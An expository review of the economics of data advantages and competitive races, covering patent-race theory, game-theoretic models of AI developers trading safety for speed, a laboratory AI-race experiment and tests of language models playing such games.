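Suppose the incumbent's data add 10 to the value of its product, and it has nothing more to learn. The entrant has no data, but each period of sales would add 2 to the value of its product, up to a maximum of 16. If both firms value money next period at 90% of money today, the average value of learning across all future periods, with later periods weighted less, is 10 for the incumbent and 10.25 for the entrant. The entrant takes the whole market immediately, although it must sell far below cost at first. If the firms value money next period at only 80% of money today, the entrant's average falls to 6.7 and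 the incumbent keeps the market. As with Anna and Ben, patience can matter more than the starting position. The example assumes that somebody will finance the entrant's losses.

If two firms have equally good products and learn at the same rate, the one with more data always wins, and its lead widens until it has little left to learn. A new technology that speeds up learning for both firms helps the leader if neither has enough data to be useful yet, because the leader's advantage arrives sooner. If both are already improving, it helps the follower, because the leader will run out of things to learn sooner.

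Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, list the conditions under which customer data give a firm a strong position. The data must add a lot of lasting value, rivals must be unable to obtain them or a good substitute, and the resulting improvements must be hard to copy. Many products do not meet all of these conditions. People choose a television for its picture more than for its recommendations. A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, so a rival's thermostat soon does nearly as well. Speech-recognition programs used to need training on each user's voice, but researchers then trained better ones on existing databases, and many companies could offer the service.

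In driver-assistance systems, the value of additional driving data may rise steeply even as each addition improves accuracy less. Moving from 90% to 99.99% accuracy may take far more data than reaching 90% did, but the last few points can decide whether the system is safe enough to use.

Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning that helps all customers from learning that helps only the customer who supplied the data. Google Maps uses reports from some drivers to warn others about traffic, so having more users makes it more attractive to new ones. A thermostat that adapts to one household makes that household reluctant to switch, but does not help the maker win other customers. A firm is best protected when its product improves through both kinds of learning.

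In this model, making a leader share its data can leave customers worse off. An entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to set low prices to gather its own, so the incumbent can charge more in the meantime.

### More facts about each customer

In all these models, each extra data point is another observation of the same kind. A firm can also learn more about each customer. A film service with a million users, for example, might know a hundred films that each of them liked instead of one. Schaefer (2025), in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?*, shows that adding such facts, which statisticians call variables, can bring increasing returns.

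Schaefer assumes that the firm has so many users that it knows exactly how strongly any two variables are correlated. He also assumes that these correlations vary independently around an average of zero. If V is their variance, then V is also the share of the variation in the target that a single variable explains on average. With k variables, the share explained, R²ₖ, is on average

k × V × the average of 1/(1 − R²ₖ₋₁).

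Without the last factor, doubling the number of variables would double the variation they explain. The factor is greater than 1 and grows as variables are added, because the earlier variables account for some of the irrelevant variation in each new one, which makes the remainder more informative. If one variable explains 0.1% of the variation, 100 variables explain roughly 11% and 200 explain roughly 28%.

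When the average correlation is not zero, new variables at first mostly duplicate information in the old ones. In this case, returns in Schaefer's simulations fall before they rise. If all the correlations are nearly the same, returns only fall. The results also depend on the variables arriving in random order. A firm that could collect the most informative ones first might see diminishing returns throughout.

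Schaefer tested the idea on a million film ratings by 6,040 users of the site MovieLens. He trained a standard recommendation program on increasing numbers of films and measured its error in predicting ratings it had not seen. Averaged over a thousand random orderings, the gain from each additional film first shrank and then grew, and it was still growing when the data ran out at 2,000 films. A company with a very large user base may therefore gain more from learning about its users than the usual square-root rules of statistics suggest. The gains must eventually stop, because error cannot fall below zero. *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction* (Colla Rizzi, 2025) likewise finds that gains from additional variables build on one another before levelling off. It also finds that a firm with a large stock of data can lose ground to a rival with better algorithms.

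### Predictions that feed research

If better data only improve a firm's forecasts, growth eventually stops. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, data alone could sustain growth only if the future were entirely predictable and a perfect forecast made unlimited output possible. They describe one important exception, in which firms use data for research.

In the basic model, accuracy determines how good a firm's product is, but in the research version it determines how much the product improves in each period, and the firm keeps every improvement. Suppose the improvement equals 0.35 minus the error variance from the earlier example. A firm with 20 data points then improves by 0.052 per period, and a firm with 200 improves by 0.095. The difference in accuracy stays at 0.043, as before, but it now adds to the leader's advantage in every period. If the two firms start with equally good products,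 the leader is 2.1 ahead after 50 periods. The lead grows despite diminishing returns to data. But Farboodi and Veldkamp caution that this applies only if information from ordinary transactions can help firms discover new technologies.

A lead can grow faster still if the results of research improve the research itself, as when a better AI system helps to design its successor. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the gain from this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrates it with a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron gives rise to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, a k of only 1.0006 doubled the reaction every two minutes. Yudkowsky outlines three possibilities for AI and treats the question of which is correct as an open problem. Improvements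 may become so much harder to find that progress fizzles out, AI may gradually speed up the growth of the whole economy, or a single system may improve itself so fast that it far surpasses everything else.

Fast growth alone does not make a lead widen. Suppose two competitors grow by the same law, and one starts 10% ahead, with a capability of 1.1 against 1. The table shows the leader's capability when the follower's reaches 10.

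| Speed of growth is proportional to | Leader's capability when the follower reaches 10 | Leader relative to follower |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of capability | 10.3 | 1.03 times |
| capability | 11 | 1.1 times |
| the square of capability | 110 | 11 times |

The middle row is ordinary exponential growth, which keeps the ratio constant. The leader's relative lead grows only in the last row, where the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson (2025) applies this to countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. Davidson argues that if growth kept accelerating for long enough after AGI, the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output, though only if it tried hard to.

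The follower does not fall further behind in time in any of these cases. If it starts six months behind, it reaches every level six months after the leader, including any ceiling at which growth stops. A widening gap in capability therefore gives a lasting advantage only if the leader can use it within those six months to hold the follower back or to take something the follower cannot recover.

Which row applies depends partly on the returns to research effort. Growth accelerates only if better tools speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. A report from the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy discusses evidence that the returns to research are diminishing, and the possibility that a few tasks that nobody can automate will hold back the rest. If AI does 90% of the work in a research project instantly, but people still need as long as before for the other 10%,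 the project runs ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI can speed it up more. How much AI already speeds up AI research has to be measured.

The lead also depends on how quickly the follower can copy. Suppose the leader's technology grows at a rate g, and the follower does no research but copies a share m of the gap between them each year. The leader's technology then settles at 1 + g/m times the follower's. If g is 10% a year and m is 50%, the leader stays 20% ahead. If g rises to 100% a year and m stays at 50%, the leader ends up with three times the follower's technology. If g kept rising steadily, the gap would widen without limit unless copying sped up too.

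Secrecy lowers m, while published results, departing employees and products that rivals can take apart raise it. Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* was also posted on the online forum LessWrong, where a commenter argues that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AI systems did all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow all the others, if it had a sizeable head start and they neither attacked it nor cut off its trade.

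## Theory: when rivals race and when they hold back

A firm that has fallen behind can keep competing, give up or gamble, and how fast the leader should go depends on which it expects. Economists first studied this in *patent races*, where the first firm to make a discovery gets most of the reward. Later models add the possibility that hurrying causes a disaster.

### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, considered identical firms that each make one investment at the start. A larger investment makes an early discovery more likely, but the date is still random. Once two firms are competing, each further rival makes every firm invest less, because its investment is less likely to win the prize. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption and got the opposite result. Their firms pay for research year by year until one succeeds. With more rivals, the contest will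 probably end sooner, so each firm spends more per year because it expects to pay for fewer years and has more to lose by being slow.

Neither model lets a firm pull ahead, because past research has no effect on a firm's chance of success today. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues let experience raise that chance in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their first example, the patent is worth enough to pay for one research programme but not two, and neither firm can speed up. If one firm starts a day earlier, the other drops out at once. Both firms know that the leader would be the first to gain enough experience for continuing to be profitable even against a rival. The leader would then never leave, and the follower, still facing a loss, would have to, so the follower saves money by leaving immediately.

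A follower stays in the race if it has some chance of *leapfrogging*, or becoming the favourite. It can leapfrog by luck when research has several stages and it finishes one first. It can also leapfrog when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay.

Suppose the patent is worth 20, and a firm can advance one step per period at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 3. Each firm knows only how far its rival had got by the end of the previous period. If two firms are level with four steps to go, both take the fast, wasteful option, and each expects a profit of 4, which is half the patent's value minus 6 in costs. A firm with no rival would go slowly and make 16. A firm two steps behind gives up, and the leader slows down. If the leader has three steps left and the follower four, the follower gives up with probability 8/9 and otherwise takes two steps, while the leader takes two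 steps with probability 4/7 in case the follower continues. As the delay before firms learn of each other's progress shrinks towards zero, so does the lead needed to make the follower give up.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added uncertainty about the technology and found that the follower keeps trying, but less hard than the leader, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. A similarly titled laboratory test, *Racing with uncertainty*, gave this theory only limited support.

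In these models, rivals race while they are close, and the pace drops once one is clearly ahead. The downside of racing is wasted money.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which going faster raises the risk of disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, which is worth 1 to the winner; otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

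The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. Against this, it runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

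s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because the cost of cutting corners shrinks. One team among five would have won only a fifth of the time, so its own caution seldom matters.

The table gives the probability of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ is 2 and e is 1. When μ is 2, the largest possible difference in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

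| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because some teams learn from it that they have a reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When everyone's capability is public, the leader skimps on safety whenever the second team is close, and the leader always wins. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, so if e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

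Neither result holds in every case. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 78% if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when capabilities are private and skill counts for much more than risk-taking, because a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

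The highest score always wins in this model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) through a number m, which they call *decisiveness*. If one of two states has a score higher by d, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A lead of 0.1 then gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. When m is small, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, and both states stay safe. In the example they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each side's own care then protects it less.

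In a patent race, a laggard that sees no hope of winning gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a laggard with some hope may instead gamble. In the model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. If enmity is high and even crude versions are likely to work, the laggard uses one immediately, before it knows how to use it safely. If it caught up, it could get the same performance at less risk, so a close race is safer in this case. If enmity is moderate or crude versions rarely work, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

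Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than a 17% chance of disaster. Above 20%, both wait at first, and if they draw level they use the weaker version. Cutting the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore lead them to take a risk they had been avoiding. Once the chance is below 17%, further improvements reduce the danger, because the states are already using their most powerful versions. These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, which real rivals may fail to do.

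*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race.

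Suppose, for illustration, that winning with a safe AGI is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −30 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and each loser's is −9. Every firm would rather that nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects somebody to build it is better off by 7 if it builds it first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but that their effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer, so limiting computing power could make catastrophe more likely. A firm that can bind itself to a slower, safer programme leads its rivals to slow down too.

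### A model of pacing

In most of these models, each firm or state chooses its level of caution once and cannot respond when a rival slows down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow two firms to change speed at any moment. They wrote the paper in September 2026, as the heads of several American AI companies were calling for *pacing*, or developing the most advanced capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. They ask when firms interested only in profit would do this without government intervention.

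Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. If time is measured in years, a capability of 3 represents three years of work at full speed. The *frontier* is the leading firm's capability. A *safety threshold*, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, a disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ, which may grow with the gap between the two. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

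Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB),

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ everywhere above the threshold. Suppose that both firms start exactly on the threshold, and let r be the rate at which they discount future profits. If both pace, they move at speed g and stay safe, and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). As a multiple of current annual profit, each firm is worth

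P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but every year brings a hazard of λ. Each firm is then worth

R = 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth more than racing when its denominator is smaller, which simplifies to

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The threshold for the hazard does not depend on the discount rate. If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and α − β = 0.1, pacing is worthwhile when it removes a hazard above 5% a year, because the firms give up half of the 10% annual growth they would get by racing.

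Whether pacing is an equilibrium depends on what each firm does when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on strategies that depend only on the two firms' current positions and the safety threshold, and compare two of them. Under the *racing strategy*, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the *pacing strategy*, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while a firm that is ahead may race for a while but then waits for its rival or safety to catch up. Firms that are level race below the threshold, keep to speed g on it, and pause if they are a little above it.

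The table adds α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and a discount rate of 20% to the example.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.7 | 7.1 | Racing only |
| 6% | 6.7 | 6.3 | Both |
| 10% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Both |
| 20% | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the 5% already worked out. Below it, either firm can secure at least the value of joint racing by going at full speed, because it faces the same danger as if both raced and earns more if its rival holds back. Neither firm would keep a promise to pace forever if doing so were worth less than joint racing.

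The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 15% in the example. When a leader is on the safety threshold and its rival always races, the leader can keep the frontier safe for a while by pacing until the rival catches up. But it slows down alone, so it gives up profit at a rate based on α instead of α − β, which comes to 15% a year. The leader therefore gains from pacing only if the hazard is above 15%, and at those levels always racing is no longer a best reply, even to a rival that always races.

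When the annual hazard is between 5% and 15%, each firm does best by matching its rival, so firms that race are locked in, though reassurance that the rival will also hold back might get them to stop. At 4%, they are not locked in, because both make more money by racing. But their profits are a poor guide to what everyone else would want, because firms in this model ignore any harm beyond their own lost profits, and a 4% annual hazard adds up to a 33% chance of disaster in ten years.

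The threat of a permanent race can also keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other always has, and races forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing can be an equilibrium exactly when it is worth at least as much as joint racing at every capability level the firms will reach. In some cases, however, both firms earn more if they cooperate by taking turns at risky development instead of pacing.

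Fudenberg and Koh's strongest result about racing is that permanent joint racing is the only possible outcome at low hazards, but they prove this only for firms that discount the future heavily enough. With the example's values of α and β, the sum of the discount rate and the hazard would have to exceed 130% a year. For more patient firms, the theorem does not rule out arrangements that slow the race without pacing it permanently.

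The longer firms wait before cooperating, the further the frontier gets ahead of safety and the less likely they are to find cooperation worthwhile. With a hazard of 10%, firms that are level with each other and above the threshold will pause only if they are less than about 1.2 years of full-speed work above it. At that distance safety would need 2.3 years to catch up, and the lost growth and continuing danger of a longer pause would outweigh its benefit.

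Faster safety research makes pacing easier. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But a discovery that makes running ahead less dangerous makes pacing harder. If it cuts the hazard from 6% to 4%, firms that had been pacing without any danger will start racing and face a 4% hazard each year. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' model, an improvement in safety leads some states to use their most powerful version.

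### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can always see the other's capability. But AI companies often have internal models more capable than those they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a model and deploying it. They assume that only deployed models earn money, create danger and become visible to the rival.

A firm that starts racing in secret can now pull ahead for L years before its rival responds. By then its lead is (1 − g)L, or six months of full-speed work if L is a year and g is 0.5. Both firms then race at full speed, so the cheat keeps its lead and the extra profits until a disaster comes. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive.

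Under constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which firms can keep pacing. With the values used above, they cannot do so at all if the hazard is below 5%. The longest lag is about eight months at a hazard of 6% and about four years at 10%. From 15% upwards, firms can keep pacing at any lag, because neither would want to race even if nobody would notice. With a 6% hazard and a one-year lag, both firms would earn more if both paced, but each would cheat, so hidden progress has turned a problem of reassurance into a prisoner's dilemma.

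A firm can therefore gain by showing its rival what it is building before deploying it. Disclosure after release would come too late to help. Fudenberg and Koh suggest disclosing through an outside evaluator working inside the company, and name METR, which tests AI models. Their calculation leaves out any danger from models that a company uses only internally.

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. They show that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the frontier only up to a definite limit. At that limit, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. If they learn somewhat faster, both eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop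 first, so they overshoot.

The outcome depends on trust as well as visibility. In a version of the model where each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and never stopping are both possible. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can then make things worse before it makes them better, because a firm that will soon find out is tempted to wait and see.

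Transparency has different effects in these models, depending on what firms learn and how they can respond. In a patent race, a follower who sees the leader's current progress gives up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close their rivals are but cannot respond to what those rivals then do, so the information mainly leads close competitors to cut corners. When firms can respond, seeing a rival's speed makes slowing down less risky. Publishing a company's capabilities once a year would mostly show rivals how close they are, while continuous monitoring of its training runs would also show whether it had kept its promises.

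### How far the assumptions hold

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has two firms, but in *Racing to Ruin* they note that the upper limit on the frontier applies to any number, because each firm that stops can count on the rest to follow. This requires every firm to be rational and to know that the others are. One firm that never stops is enough to keep the frontier moving, and if each of five rivals is independently 90% likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all five are is only 59%.

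Both firms in the example also know the hazard and exactly where the safety threshold is. Suppose instead that one firm puts the hazard at 10% and the other at 4%. With the same payoffs, the second firm expects to do better by racing, whatever the first does, so it will not pace. The most optimistic firm can therefore set the speed for everyone, even if its forecast is the least accurate. Its error may have no consequences for years, like that of the careless trader who ignores a rare disaster. Evidence that leads the firms to agree on an estimate could help, if that estimate is above the cutoff.

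A disaster in the model destroys both firms' profits, which gives each a selfish reason to be careful, but many kinds of harm would fall mainly on other people. If the chance of disaster is 10% a year but only three in ten disasters would end the firms' profits, profit-seeking firms act as if the risk were 3% a year, and they race. If harm falls only on whoever causes it, a firm no longer needs to fear its rival's haste. Stafford and colleagues made this assumption in their own model, and their main results held because a state could still take risks to avoid losing.

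In the model, safety progress arrives at a fixed rate, g, whatever the firms do. In practice, AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. If a company that slows down moves staff and computers to safety work, g rises and pacing becomes easier to sustain. But if researchers need more advanced models to make progress on safety, slowing the frontier may slow safety too. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the lower cutoff would rise from 5% to 8%, and firms facing a 6% hazard would go back to racing.

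None of these models of dangerous races includes selection. In the pacing model, a firm that falls behind earns less but never runs out of money, because development costs nothing. A real company that paces may lose its investors before its rival has time to respond. For firms that depend on outside finance, the hazard could therefore have to be well above the model's cutoffs before pacing is worthwhile.

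## Laboratory experiments on racing

The first laboratory tests of race models were patent races, in which hurrying only costs money. In later experiments, hurrying could also wipe out a player's earnings.

### Effort and risk in earlier contests

Harris and Vickers predicted that the leader in a patent race would try harder than the follower. In Zizzo's 2002 test of their model, leaders spent no more on research than followers who were still reasonably close. Players who were level did spend more as the finish approached, but this may only reflect a general tendency, which Zizzo could not explain, to spend more after making progress.

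*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports results closer to the theory. Players faced a random, anonymous rival in each race. They invested most when level, less when ahead and least when behind. Players who started ahead were more likely to win, and skill cannot explain this advantage because the experimenters decided who started ahead.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, varied the strength of competition by changing how much two firms earn when their technology is equally good. Competition is stronger when these level firms earn less. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader earns 10, a follower earns nothing, and level firms earn 4 each under weak competition but 1 each under strong competition. Under strong competition, a level firm then gains 9 rather than 6 by moving ahead, and a follower gains 1 rather than 4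 by drawing level. As these incentives suggest, players with level firms invested more when competition was stronger, and players whose firms had fallen behind invested less.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews tournament studies, which test whether people gamble more when they compete for a prize. People often take bigger risks when they have little chance of winning, when a risk can improve their rank, or when the winner takes most of the reward. The effect also varies with the rules, the players' gender and their earlier wins or losses. A player who is behind may thus invest less but gamble more, because someone who expects to lose anyway risks little by gambling.

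### The AI race experiment

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, going faster carries a risk. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 340 completed the task. The software paired players at random, and each pair represented two companies racing for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, or the two split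 it if they were level.

The winner, or each player in a tie, might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything. A loser faced no setback and kept the payments from each round.

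The table shows what a player can expect to earn, under Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, if both players make the same choice in every round of the race.

| Choices throughout the race | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both Safe (each player)** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both Unsafe (each player)** | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| **Unsafe against a Safe rival** | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
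| **Safe against an Unsafe rival** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, a player who must stick to one choice for the whole race does best by matching the rival, so if both play Unsafe, neither gains by switching to Safe alone. But players could change their choice each round, which made a little Unsafe play profitable even at 90%. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe move in a nine-round race wins by half a step. It brings only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. The rival can cancel the lead by choosing Unsafe once in reply.

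Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, putting them on public record before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' attitudes to risk to predict how they raced, and measured those attitudes beforehand by offering six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

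Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% condition, which the researchers added after seeing how the first players behaved. This looks like a response to the lower risk, but the differences between the conditions are not statistically significant in regressions that allow for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk. The researchers ran the three conditions at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players analysed in the 10% condition and 23% in the 60% condition.

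### What predicted Unsafe choices

After their planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han explored how choices depended on the course of the race, using 2,888 decisions made from the second round on by 338 players in 172 pairs. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. In one of their simpler regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. Players who had opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

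The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this estimate applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had not, a lead went with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler regression that combines all these situations shows no clear effect of position. Position is also hard to separate from habit, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so many leaders were inclined to take risks from the start.

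Exploratory results like these need confirmation with new players, because a researcher who looks at enough possible patterns will find some by luck. Someone who tests 20 irrelevant factors at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to matter. The result on position only just passes that threshold, with a p-value of 0.048. (A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there is really none.)

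The response to the rival's last move is better supported, with a p-value of 0.002 in the same regression. But Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a different type of regression, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others. In that regression, the effect is less than half as large and its p-value is 0.057. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the same data and got almost exactly the original coefficients. This confirms the calculation, but a replication would require new races.

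Even a confirmed pattern might not show that one player's move causes the other's. After the first round, a rival is partly reacting to what the player did earlier. An experimenter could avoid this problem by having people play against a computer that follows a fixed script.

The experiment also cannot measure the effect of competition, because every player had one rival and raced for the same prize. The unsafe option paid more in every round, so some players might have chosen it even without a rival. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to include some players without rivals, or vary the rewards of being ahead as Aghion and colleagues did.

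### The evolutionary model

To interpret their results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which a population of players gradually copies whichever strategies earn more. It contains four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

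If one player's strategy earns d units more than another's, the second player adopts it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where β measures how strongly people respond to differences in earnings. Players also switch to a random strategy from time to time. Fernández Domingos and Han call β the intensity of selection, but the process is imitation, which is an incentive response.

When β is 2, most of the model's population plays Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. According to Pham and colleagues, the model predicts Unsafe play in 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of decisions, respectively. Real players chose Unsafe in 64%, 56% and 56% of decisions, far from these predictions.

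Fernández Domingos and Han got a much better fit by lowering β to 0.01 and making random switches more common. With β at 2, a player has a 98% chance of copying a strategy that earns 2 units more, while with β at 0.01, the chance is 62% even for a strategy that earns 50 units more. The better fit therefore depends largely on the assumption that people respond weakly to what they earn. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the four strategies after seeing how participants had played, so the fit is not independent evidence for their explanation. Each participant played a single race, so they could not copy successful strategies from one race to the next.

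According to the model, when the maximum risk is 90%, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe can do better by losing on purpose. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind for the whole race. That player gives up the prize but can expect to keep 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 from tying and facing the setback.

### Differences from a real AI race

In the experiment, the setback fell entirely on the player who had taken the risk. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each AI company bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. A shared danger would weaken the incentive to be careful, and it would make staying behind less attractive because the loser could not escape a disaster. The experiment may therefore understate how tempting it is to race when the danger is shared.

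Players also saw their rival's last move, accumulated risk and exact position after every round, so they could answer an Unsafe move with one of their own as easily as they could reward a Safe one. An experimenter would have to delay or hide some of this information to test the problem of hidden progress that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

Each participant decided alone, within two minutes, and could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. In a company, a decision may take years to show its results, and investors may demand more speed while safety staff or a regulator demand less. The experiment cannot show which of these demands would have more influence.

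### Language models as players

Researchers can run many more games with language models than with people. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same two-player race. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more strongly than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

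The models' caution depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers assigned a model the most risk-loving of six personalities instead of the most cautious, the share of its choices that were Unsafe rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models may also fail to follow the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time.

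In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used four language models to test how changes in the rules affect conflict. In each round, players chose whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as the equivalent of speeding up in a race. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each set of rules.

| Rules | Games that ended in an attack |
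|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with three players | 81.3% |
| The same as the first, but players know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| The same as the first, but players can exchange messages | 42.5% |

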